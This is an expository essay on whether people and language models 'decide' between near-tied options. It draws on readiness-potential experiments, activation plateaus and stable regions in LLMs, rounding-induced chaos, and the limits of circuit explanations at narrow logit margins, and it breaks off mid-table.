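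The model also explains the slow build-up, even though it treats the decision as complete only when $x$ crosses the threshold. Researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. Every recording they include ends with a crossing, so the average climbs towards that point even when individual recordings are irregular.

Schurger and his co-authors modelled only *when* someone moves, but the shopper has to choose *which* can to take. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) studied choices between options, comparing arbitrary choices with ones that had consequences. Participants first rated 50 charities from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to give each $1,000. They then saw 360 pairs of causes and pressed a left or right key for each pair. In deliberate trials, the cause they selected could win a real donation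 of $1,000 in a lottery. In arbitrary trials, both causes would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. The analysis covered 18 people.

| Type of trial | Average response time | Selections that matched the earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
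| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

The ratings guided the deliberate selections and had almost no effect on the arbitrary ones. Only the deliberate selections took longer when the ratings were close, as one would expect if people weighed the causes only in those trials.

In the brain recordings, a clear readiness potential appeared before arbitrary key presses, but the researchers found none before deliberate ones. The voltage fell significantly during the last second before the press in 14 of 18 participants in arbitrary trials and in 5 of 18 in deliberate trials. One of the six statistical analyses was inconclusive about whether the potential was absent in deliberate trials, and Maoz and colleagues allow that it may only be much weaker there. A different signal, which reflects preparation of the left or right hand, was the same in both conditions,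 so the difference in readiness potential does not seem to come from the movement itself.

To explain the results, Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model. Each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach the threshold wins. One pair of accumulators follows the person's values and settles deliberate trials. Another pair, in a movement area beneath the electrode, mostly accumulates noise and settles arbitrary trials. In easy deliberate trials, the fitted push was 0.23 for the higher-rated cause and 0.06 for the other. In easy arbitrary trials, the two were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was almost three times as strong as in the easy deliberate trials. The researchers built the division between values and noise into the model, so its good fit shows that their explanation is possible but doesn't prove that the brain works this way.

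The experiment also left out the case most like a near-tie with consequences, in which someone must send $1,000 to one of two charities they rated exactly equal. In the deliberate trials, the two charities' ratings always differed by at least one point, and in the arbitrary trials, the key press changed nothing for either charity. The experiment therefore does not show whether the brain would settle such a tie as it settles a meaningless key press or would keep looking for a difference.

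### Fluctuations that nobody has measured

The evidence for the accumulator model is indirect. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) point out in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that no experiment had recorded the proposed fluctuations and followed them to a movement. Researchers had inferred them from averages over many trials and from how long people waited before moving.

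Bogler and colleagues also tested how much the noise in the model contributes to reaching the threshold. In 10,000 simulated trials with the 2012 settings, the steady push contributed 0.7 units on average before the crossing, while the noise's contributions averaged zero. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. The door opens during a rattle, but most of the force came from the strong person. In Schurger's 2018 version, $I/k$ is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, and the threshold is 0.1256, so the push would reach the threshold even without noise. In both versions, however, only the noise makes one trial differ from the next.

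A rival model has no continuous noise. It draws a starting point and a rate of climb at random when the trial begins, and $x$ then rises in a straight line. Bogler and colleagues found that this model also reproduces the readiness potential and the typical spread of waiting times. It predicts that people respond faster to a sudden click when the voltage is already more negative, a result that had seemed to favour the accumulator. Given the evidence available in 2023, the brain might make the decision early or late.

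The timing matters less for picking than for the debate about free will, because in both models a random quantity unrelated to the merits of the options varies from trial to trial. The models do not require the brain to be fundamentally random. Bogler and colleagues note that the noise may only stand for unmeasured causes. Similarly, the state of the batch on a server can affect a language model's answer, but the user cannot see it.

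### From the shopper to the model

Suppose a neuroscientist could show the shopper that a fluctuation in her motor cortex sent her hand to the left. She would have no reason to put the can back or to deny that she had selected it, because she wanted soup, saw that any can would do and took one. But the fluctuation would not be her reason for taking the left can in particular, and she would have no other reason for taking that one. The luck objection to free will starts from similar cases, in which a person's reasons don't settle which option she takes, but much more depends on the outcome.

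This verdict depends on two facts about her. She has preferences, which gave her a reason to take soup but no reason to favor either can, and she accepts either outcome. A roulette ball that lands on red hasn't picked red, because it has no preferences. Acceptance matters just as much. Suppose a pharmacist reaches for one of two similar bottles, only one of which holds the right drug, and a tremor sends her hand to the wrong one. She has made a mistake, which she would correct if she noticed, because she prefers the bottle with the right drug.

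A near-tie between logits, such as a probability of 51% for "No" and 49% for "Yes", doesn't show whether a model is indifferent between the answers or uncertain which is true. In other near-ties, the two tokens might simply be synonyms. A person who is evenly divided over whether a bridge will hold is uncertain but far from indifferent, and a model might likewise have conflicting information about which answer is true. Researchers need other evidence, such as the forced-choice experiments they have run on models, to establish whether models have preferences at all and whether any of their ties reflect indifference.

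A speaker who wanted to tell us where Feynman was born would accept either "Queens" or "New York City", so it is at least harmless to say that the model "picked" one. The 33 mathematics problems on which Qwen's final answer changed with the load are different, because each has only one correct answer, and anyone trying to solve one would object to a rounding error determining the result. However, the text may have split much earlier, between two equally good ways of starting a sentence, and only later led to different results. A human solver could also pick between those wordings without preferring either, while still caring about the final number.

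## Experiments that perturb activations and watch the answer

In one sense of the word, a decision is an internal commitment that forms before the output and survives small disturbances. Researchers can look for such a commitment in an open model, because they can change its activations by any amount and see what happens to the output. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream, the running list of activations, at one token position after an early layer.
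2. Change that list of numbers by a measured amount in some direction.
3. Put the changed list back and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Measure how far the output has moved, then repeat with larger changes.

The output may change in proportion to the perturbation, or it may barely change until the perturbation is large enough and then jump. We would expect the second pattern if the later layers protect an answer against disturbance.

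### Plateaus in GPT-2

The idea that a language model's states fall into stable regions goes back largely to two projects from 2024. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) perturbed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 768 numbers in the stream at each position. They gave it prompts of ten tokens of web text and changed the stream at the last position, just before the second layer. In the main version of the test, they treated the 768 numbers as an arrow and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence barely changed until the arrow had turned about 40°. They call this flat stretch an *activation plateau*.

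A 40° turn moves the tip of the arrow by 68% of the arrow's length. Rounding all 768 numbers to bfloat16 changes each by at most 0.4%, which turns the arrow by less than a quarter of a degree. Rounding once this early is therefore far too small a change to leave the plateau. But rounding continues in every later layer, and no later layer can reduce the effect of an error in the output layer, where Du and colleagues found TinyLlama's exact ties.

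For comparison, the researchers started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The output changed as soon as they began rotating these. So the plateaus surround the activations that real text produces, rather than all activations. Heimersheim warned that this result might be trivial and show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations no text would produce.

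He and Mendel also reported that the output changed sooner when they pushed an activation towards that of another real prompt than when they pushed it in a random direction. In a later edit, Heimersheim wrote that he had become less confident in this result after work with another colleague in September 2024, because the choice of random baseline might explain most of the difference. The first report had already found that the output was far less sensitive to random directions that ignored the covariance of real activations than to those that matched it, so the size of the difference depended on how the random directions were chosen. The doubt applies only to the comparison of directions, not to the plateaus.

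### From one prompt to another

In the second project, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's. If $A$ and $B$ are the two activations after the first layer, the changed activation is $A + \alpha(B - A)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values. The researchers inserted it into the run on the first prompt and measured

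$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

where $F$ gives the residual stream after the last layer, from which the model computes its scores.

In one pair of prompts, the small model Qwen2-0.5B continues "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet" and "The house at the end of the street was in" with "a". Along the path between the two prompts, the output stayed close to the first result, jumped, and then stayed close to the second. The difference between the scores of "quiet" and "a" followed much the same pattern, so the model's predictions jumped too. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes *stable regions*.

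For prompts with similar meanings, such as a dusty book giving off "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost a straight line. The researchers conclude that such pairs probably share a region. The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump, because the researchers plotted each distance as a fraction of $d(1)$, which hides the size of the total change. Models with random weights, which have no stable regions, also give nearly straight lines.

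The researchers then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and repeated the test on five models: Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and OLMo with 1 and 7 billion. The typical jump was steeper in the larger models of each family. It also grew steeper during training, and its steepness levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

To see the regions, the researchers coloured each point on a two-dimensional slice of OLMo-7B's activation space by how closely the resulting output resembled the output for each of three prompts. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. After 2.75 trillion training tokens, the slice had solid patches with sharp borders. In a few slices, existing patches seemed to have split during training. When the researchers perturbed activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B rather than the first, the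 jump in output was more gradual but still clear. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

These stable regions are much larger than the *polytopes* that earlier researchers studied, the small cells within which a network with simple on-off units computes a single linear function. On a path that crossed one border between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. Most of these sign changes therefore make little difference to the output, and many can happen without changing the model's prediction.

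### Does the network correct errors?

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory of how networks store concepts predicts them. Many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents a concept, such as "French" or "past tense", as a direction in activation space, called a *feature*. *Superposition* means having more features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, five features in a plane could point 72° apart. Turning one on at strength 1 would also give a reading of 0.31, the cosine of 72°, along each of its two neighbours. A network that calculates with such features has to suppress these false readings, perhaps by ignoring everything below a threshold. It would then ignore small perturbations too, which would produce a plateau.

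Plateaus can also arise without superposition. A network with a separate dimension for every feature would have no false readings to suppress, but values below 0.3 could still have no effect because training rewarded the network for giving the same answer to slightly different inputs. Since both kinds of network can have plateaus, telling them apart requires predicting which perturbations will have no effect.

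Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a network responds more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push split between two, as it should if it suppresses false readings and keeps real ones. They built candidate features by averaging the difference in activations across at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the activations of 30 unrelated prompts towards each candidate, and towards mixtures of two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold.

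Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be these angles for two pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture, with $\varphi$ setting the proportions. The researchers fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

When $p = 2$, a mixture ends the plateau at the same angle as a pure direction, after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity. When $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a larger angle. For example, if each pure direction ends the plateau at 30°, an even mixture would also end it at 30° when $p = 2$, but at 32° when $p = 2.4$. If each feature had a completely separate threshold, the mixture would have to reach 45°.

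For directions representing wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the fit gave $p = 2.40$. Candidate features built from prompt pairs averaged about 2.3 across six models, and candidates from two other methods gave smaller values, still above 2. Random directions gave about 2, as did averaged differences between randomly paired prompts, a control that shares the statistics of real activations but not their meaning. This design avoids much of the baseline problem from 2024 because it compares each pair of directions with mixtures of the same two directions.

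The effect is small (30° versus 32°), and it was measured along directions that may only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network whose true features were known, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that $p$ fell towards 2 as they turned away from those features, so the values measured for language models may be too low. The test makes it more likely that plateaus involve some protection of meaningful directions, but it does not prove that the models compute in superposition.

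*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect that also differs from this kind of correction. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream on nearly every token, whether or not anyone has disturbed the stream.

### Rounding errors that vanish or grow

The perturbations in these experiments are enormous compared with rounding errors. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, went to the other extreme. They changed the numbers entering the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts close to the limit of 32-bit precision, and found three regimes:

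- In the *constant* regime, rounding removes the change completely and the final activations are identical to the last bit.
- In the *chaotic* regime, the change survives and sets off different roundings in later layers. These outweigh the original change, so its direction hardly matters.
- In the *signal-dominated* regime, the change is large enough for the output to follow it much as exact mathematics predicts.

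The early layers largely determine whether a tiny change vanishes or grows. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest change that left every bit of the output the same averaged about $9 \times 10^{-11}$ over 4,096 directions. This size varied little between directions to which the network is very sensitive and those to which it is hardly sensitive. Lower precision makes the regimes begin at larger changes and higher precision at smaller ones, but neither removes them.

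The word "chaotic" overstates the effect on the answer. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of general knowledge, most tiny changes to the input left Llama's final activations unchanged, but the average ratio of output change to input change was 8.8 million. The average is so large because the output occasionally jumps, and the ratio divides that jump by a tiny input change. The greatest drift in the final activations was about 0.015, while the average margin between the top two tokens was 0.54 logits. On a set of harmful requests, the drift was 0.0001 and the margin stayed at 0.6175 to four decimal places.

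These results fit with the plateaus. A change of $10^{-10}$ that grows a millionfold is still only $10^{-4}$, far too small to show on the plots from GPT-2. The plateaus look flat on those plots but vary slightly at smaller scales. These variations can change a token only where the top two scores are almost equal.

Islam and colleagues constructed such a near-tie by perturbing the France prompt until its top two tokens had nearly the same score. They then mapped which token won on a grid of points $10^{-10}$ apart. The grid broke into 861 separate patches, where a smooth boundary would have produced two, and about 16% of neighbouring points had different winners. At this scale, asking which side of the boundary the model is on makes no sense, because the next representable state may be on the other side. They also blame numerical instability for the high failure rates others have reported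 in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test any such system.

### When small differences feed back

When a model writes a long answer, a difference that survives one step can grow in the next. In ordinary decoding, the difference can affect later steps only by changing a token or through the model's stored computations. Some newer methods can also carry it forward in the next input without changing a token. During reasoning, *Soft Thinking* averages the input vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back to the model instead of selecting one token. With "Yes" at 49% and "No" at 51%, the next input is an almost even mixture, and a rounding error shifts the mixture slightly instead of replacing one word with the other.

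Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified loop in which the model repeatedly reads a fixed prompt and one blended vector. Depending on the temperature and on a fixed direction added to the activations, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic. In a chaotic loop, small differences grow on average by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step, where $\lambda$ is positive. At that rate, a difference of $10^{-15}$ takes about $30/\lambda$ steps to reach one percent. Two of the chaotic loops had $\lambda$ of 0.098 and 0.437, so this would take roughly 305 and 69 steps.

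Jones ran the loops of a small Qwen model twice in 64-bit precision, changing only how the program batched them. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 repeating ones. When the shapes of the computations stayed the same, every pair of runs was bit-for-bit identical. In bfloat16, the rounding errors were so large that even the internal states of repeating loops drifted apart within a step or two.

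An exploratory test used 128 addition problems in bfloat16, with a short Soft Thinking procedure instead of the simplified loop. Changing only the batch layout changed 47% of the answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and 41% of those from one with 7 billion. Jones then repeated the test, but before each soft step he replaced the model's stored computations and scores with those from a run in which the request was alone in its batch. The shares of changed answers fell to 0.8% and zero, respectively. Almost all the changed answers were therefore due to differences carried from step to step, rather than to rounding within a single step. This correction helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical fix, because it needs the reference run it is meant to reproduce.

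The procedure was also doing badly at arithmetic. In a related test with 96 additions, the smaller model got 23 right at the temperature where the batch changed 56% of its answers. At a higher temperature, the smaller model got 90 right and the larger model got all 96, and the batch changed neither model's answers. With greedy decoding at the less favourable settings, no answers changed in the smaller model and 10 of 96 changed in the larger.

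Changing the batch size altered 21% of the larger model's Soft Thinking answers on 256 grade-school mathematics problems, but only 2.3% of its answers from ordinary greedy decoding with written reasoning. It is unclear whether blending tokens caused the difference, because 17.6% of answers still changed when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, and Jones could not distinguish that rate from 21%.

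He also tested three models trained to reason at length, using both Soft Thinking and ordinary sampling. Of the 293 answers that changed, 290 were on problems where the model hit a length limit in at least one run. When both runs finished within the limits, only 3 of 957 answers changed. Completed reasoning may tend to settle on an answer, but the problems a model finishes quickly are probably also easier, which could explain the low rate. With a longer limit, 8.6% of one model's Soft Thinking answers still changed on a smaller set of problems.

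### Stability as a test of decision

None of these researchers explains what it means for a model to decide, but their results suggest an account. On this account, a model has decided on an answer when its state is well inside a stable region, but not when its state is at a boundary. Researchers could measure this without relying on the model's own report, and a model could be more or less decided. The account also fits how we talk about people, since we say someone has made up her mind when small distractions no longer change what she will do.

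The proposal needs some revision before it can be tested. Janiak and colleagues use "stable region" to mean an area where the output as a whole hardly changes, but two tokens can be nearly tied throughout such an area. A model might be well inside the region for "name the birthplace" while "Queens" and "New York" remain almost equally likely, so a small perturbation can change the word. The relevant region is the set of states that lead to the same specified outcome.

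For a single token, the distance to the boundary is easy to calculate at the last layer. If $h$ is the final stream, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rows of the output matrix for the top two tokens, and $m$ is the margin between them, the shortest change to $h$ that makes them tie has length

$$r = \frac{m}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}$$

So at the last layer, the proposal is the margin condition in different units. It adds to that condition only at earlier layers, where the remaining computation may shrink or enlarge a disturbance.

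The shortest route from a state to the decision boundary runs in one particular direction, and few disturbances point that way. In 768 dimensions, a random push typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. Rounding noise can therefore leave an answer unchanged even when a small, aimed push would change it, as when researchers steer a model along a direction linked to a particular decision. Whether a state is "well inside" the boundary depends on the kind of disturbance, and for the question of whether rounding made the choice, the relevant disturbance is rounding noise.

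An unstable state also doesn't always mean an unstable answer. Jones found that nearby states kept drifting apart in one chaotic loop, yet the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps. In long answers, a near-tie between "so" and "therefore" may change the text without changing the conclusion. The mathematics problems that Qwen answered under different server loads fit this pattern, since the wording changed far more often than the final number. Determining whether the model had settled on a number requires checking which answers its continuations reach, because the margin at one token doesn't show this.

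With these repairs, a model can count as having decided even when it reaches a confident answer by a bad route. Suppose the old riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of bricks appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. A user asks which is heavier, a pound of feathers or *two* pounds of bricks, and the model replies that they weigh the same, with a margin of eight logits. No rounding error will change that answer, so the model has decided. I think this is right if "decided" means committed, just as a juror who convicts because she dislikes the defendant's face has made a decision, though a bad one.

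That verdict is wrong if a decision is a selection made for reasons, because the extra pound of bricks made no difference to the answer. A program that prints "Yes" to every question is a more extreme case. It has no boundary between answers, so its answer is completely stable, yet it has decided nothing. To count as a decision, a stable answer must also be sensitive to the things that matter. The 2026 test of error correction is faintly encouraging, since models responded more to meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. But responding to the concept of wealth is very different from responding to the right fact in an argument.

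A reasoned answer can have a small margin. For example, a user might ask which of two flats to rent. The model compares the rent, light and commute for 300 tokens, finds the flats closely matched and writes "I would take the", with "second" ahead of "first" by 0.05 logits. Rounding could reverse that order, so by the stability test the model has not decided. The test seems too strict as a general rule. People choosing between charities they had rated almost equally sometimes went against their own ratings, and we would still say they decided which one to support.

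One reply is that the model commits to an answer when it writes the word "second". After that, the following sentences will probably recommend the second flat, and a later rounding error is unlikely to change the recommendation back to the first. People often settle a decision in a similar way, by saying it aloud. But on this view rounding helped to produce the commitment, and the comparison of the flats explains only why the model could still have recommended either one.

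The comparison may still have influenced the answer. If the user had added that the second flat has no heating, a model that was really comparing the two should have moved firmly to the first. The confident answer about bricks fails this kind of check because it didn't change when the number of bricks doubled. Testing whether an answer rests on reasons requires changing the facts in the prompt as well as the digits in the activations.

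## Circuit explanations of answers with narrow margins

Researchers often study which facts in a prompt an answer depends on by changing one fact and looking for the parts of the network whose activity changes. They hope to find a *circuit*, a small set of the model's components and connections that accounts for most of its performance on a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates this research programme to 2020 and describes its later spread to language models. A circuit can explain why a model gives different answers to two prompts, but it is less clear that it can explain an answer whose logit was only a few hundredths higher than the next answer's.

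### A circuit for naming the right person

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

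GPT-2 small has 144 *attention heads*, units that bring information from earlier positions in the text. *Activation patching* tests what a component contributes by running the model on two prompts and inserting the component's activation from one run into the other. Here the second prompt had the same form but three unrelated names. If inserting a head's output from that run makes the logit difference fall sharply, the head carried information about who should receive the drink. Wang and his co-authors used a refinement called *path patching*, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the model.

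Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and *Name Mover* heads copy the name that remains. *Negative Name Mover* heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of its original value.

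### What averages and confident prompts leave out

An average of 3.56 is compatible with some very narrow margins. Three sentences with logit differences of 7.00, 3.66 and 0.02 would produce it. If the circuit's logit difference were 0.46 lower on each, it would still give the right name for the first two sentences and the wrong one for the third. In general, a circuit is certain to reproduce the winner between two tokens only if

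$$|m_C - m| < |m|$$

where $m$ is the model's logit difference and $m_C$ is the circuit's. The 0.46 is also a difference between two averages, so the errors on individual sentences could be larger and partly cancel.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a margin condition of this kind to prove that, under certain assumptions, one model has two distinct circuits with nearly equal logits. Both circuits reproduce the model's answers where the margin is wide enough. At a near-tie they could disagree, and we could not tell from their average scores which to believe. Similar models can also produce the same behaviour using different parts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 models differing only in their training seed needed either two or three heads to carry the answer on the Mary-and-John task, although all were about 99% accurate.

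The logit difference also leaves out every token except the two names. On average, GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 49%, and most of the rest presumably went to other words, such as "the". A sentence could therefore have a logit difference of 4 even if "Mary" and "the" were nearly tied.

Passages that give the two names nearly equal logits are easy to produce. Wang and colleagues wrote passages that mention both people twice, by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The mean logit difference dropped to 1.23 and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, so many of these passages probably had differences close to zero.

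Other studies select prompts on which the model is confident. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model in which only a few neurons are active at a time and trained it on children's stories. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%, and a circuit of 11 neurons reproduced at least 95% of that probability. They then repeated the analysis on 15 more prompts, all with a target probability of at least 80%.

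The lowest target probability among these prompts was 81.5%. No other token could have had more than 18.5%, so the margin was at least $\ln(81.5/18.5)$, or about 1.5 logits. Choosing prompts with clear predictions is sensible when testing a method, since those predictions are easier to trace. But the standard of success would not work at a near-tie. If the top token has 51% and the second has 49%, a circuit that reproduces 95% of the top token's probability gives it about 48.5%, and the second token may become the more likely one.

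### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

If a circuit explains how a model chooses between two names, it should also produce the wrong name when the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on the same task by comparing the 884 errors GPT-2 small made on 100,000 new sentences with a sample of 10,000 correct answers. They used the 26-head circuit from 2022 and circuits from three automatic search methods. The automatic methods looked for circuits that matched the model's full output probabilities, including on sentences the model got wrong.

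| Circuit | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Gap | Gap after matching margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 points | 80.1 points |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 points | 79.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 points | 39.5 points |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 points | 81.9 points |

The researchers got these figures by replacing the parts of the model outside each circuit with averages. There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit named the right person in about 85% of the cases where GPT-2 small named the wrong one, so it describes how to do the task better than it describes what the model does.

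Errors tend to have narrow margins, where a small inaccuracy in a circuit can change the winner. To check whether this explained the gap, Zhang and colleagues used *margin matching*, pairing each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of its own. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. For the 26-head circuit, the gap shrank by only about four points. The gap remained positive in all 12 combinations of circuit and replacement method on this task, although for EAP-IG with one method it fell from 46.4 to 21.6 points.

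Margins mattered more on multiple-choice science questions. One circuit in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of correct answers whose margins matched those of the errors. Narrow margins were enough to account for the whole gap between correct answers and errors. In Gemma-2-2B, on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after this matching at several circuit sizes.

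Each error was paired with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of its own, but both margins could be large. For example, an error with a margin of 2.00 could be paired with a correct answer at 2.08. The results therefore don't show how circuits perform on near-ties in particular. Rounding also probably didn't cause the name errors, because the researchers ran those experiments in 32-bit precision with a fixed rule for ties.

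The researchers could trace the causes of many of the errors. For example, GPT-2 small completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Zhang and his co-authors added heads to the 26-head circuit at 63 combinations of head and position. On fresh sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

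The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more errors than before. The researchers corrected 107 of these by replacing the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from the word "snack". So the object being given influenced which person the model named. Such a small influence hardly changes an average logit difference of 3.56, but it can determine the answer when the two names have similar logits.

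### Answers that flip when the wording changes

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of grade-school math problems for *Fragile Reasoning*, each with an original and a reworded version. They reworded about half by replacing the characters' names and the rest by rewriting numbers, such as changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the reworded version.

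To locate the difference inside each model, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream after every layer to show what token the model would predict if it stopped there. They recorded the first layer at which the top token differed between the two versions. For 60 flipped problems per model, they also patched activations from the original problem into the reworded one, layer by layer, at the positions where the two versions differed.

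| Model | Flips | First differing layer, flipped | First differing layer, not flipped | Correct answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

On average, the flipped problems diverged about two layers earlier. That layer predicted individual flips only weakly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude from the patching that Llama's failures are localized, while those of the other two models are spread over many components. But when they tried to repair the failures by steering, which adds a fixed correction to the activations, they recovered only 12.2% of the lost answers even in Llama.

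Rounding is not the main cause of these flips. In Xin and colleagues' test of a larger model, a change in server load altered only 2.5% of final answers to similar problems. Rewording changes the input and can move the logits much further than rounding can.

An answer can flip because its margin was small or because rewording the prompt moved the logits a lot. If the correct token leads by $m$ and rewording moves the logits against it by $s$, the answer changes when $s > m$. A trivial shift of 0.1 is enough to overturn a margin of 0.05, but a rewording that overturns a margin of 4 must have seriously disrupted the computation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) supports this division into margin and sensitivity in a study of misleading hints. Across 207 combinations of model and hint, the rate at which models followed the hint correlated with the margin that remained after it. The paper gives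 more weight to how closely the results fit a single curve than to this correlation, which is weak evidence by itself because both quantities come from the same probabilities.

Han and his co-authors did not measure margins, so we can't tell how many of their flips were narrow. One result suggests some were. In Qwen, patching restored none of the 60 answers, but switching off a single attention or feed-forward block restored many. Removing the feed-forward block of one layer was enough in 29 cases. Those blocks may have caused the failures, but if two answers had nearly equal scores, removing almost any block could have put the right one ahead, and 28 layers gave many chances for that.

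In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) measured how much the margin affects such interventions. They simulated a five-member committee with Qwen2.5-7B and perturbed the model's activations near the last layer as it generated text. The text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at positions with narrow margins, and in none of 2,560 trials at positions with wide margins.

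Perturbations in a direction chosen to narrow the margin changed the text in 43.3% of trials, compared with 2.5% for those chosen to widen it. Researchers can therefore learn something about a narrow answer from an intervention if they compare it with equally large perturbations in other directions. The margin alone does not show how large a perturbation must be to change the text, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai warn against reading it as a calibrated distance to the boundary.

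### Why this rather than that

Philosophers distinguish between explaining why something happened and explaining why it happened rather than something else. The second is a *contrastive explanation*, and whether it succeeds depends on the alternative. The chapter *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example of Adam, who ate an apple because he was hungry. His hunger explains why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate it rather than a pear.

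Activation patching is contrastive in this sense because it compares two prompts. It can explain why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" when John gives the drink and "John" when Mary gives it. When rounding flips an answer, the prompt is the same in both runs and every head does almost exactly the same thing, so a head's role in the task cannot explain why the outputs differ.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a similar problem, how to explain a chance event such as the decay of an atom that might have stayed intact. In *Causal Explanation*, he argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. As *The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999) describes his position, we can explain why the atom decayed by describing what led up to it, but not why it decayed rather than staying intact.

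Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain events that were not bound to happen, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. This seems right when one outcome is much more likely than the others. If a loaded die lands on six 90% of the time, the loading explains well why it landed on six rather than one. The loading explains this much less well if it makes six only very slightly more likely than one.

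### A margin of 0.02

Suppose that, for one sentence about Mary and John, the heads that copy "Mary" add 3.00 to the logit difference and other heads subtract 2.98. Nothing else affects the difference except a rounding error $\varepsilon$, and both names are well ahead of every other word. The logit difference is then

$$m = 3.00 - 2.98 + \varepsilon = 0.02 + \varepsilon$$

The numbers are invented, but Negative Name Movers are an example of heads in a real model that oppose others in this way. The table shows what happens when the model runs in two different batches and when each group of heads is removed. The removal results are simplified by leaving out any heads that would take over, although backup heads partly replace missing Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

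| Run | Logit difference | Output |
|---|---|---|
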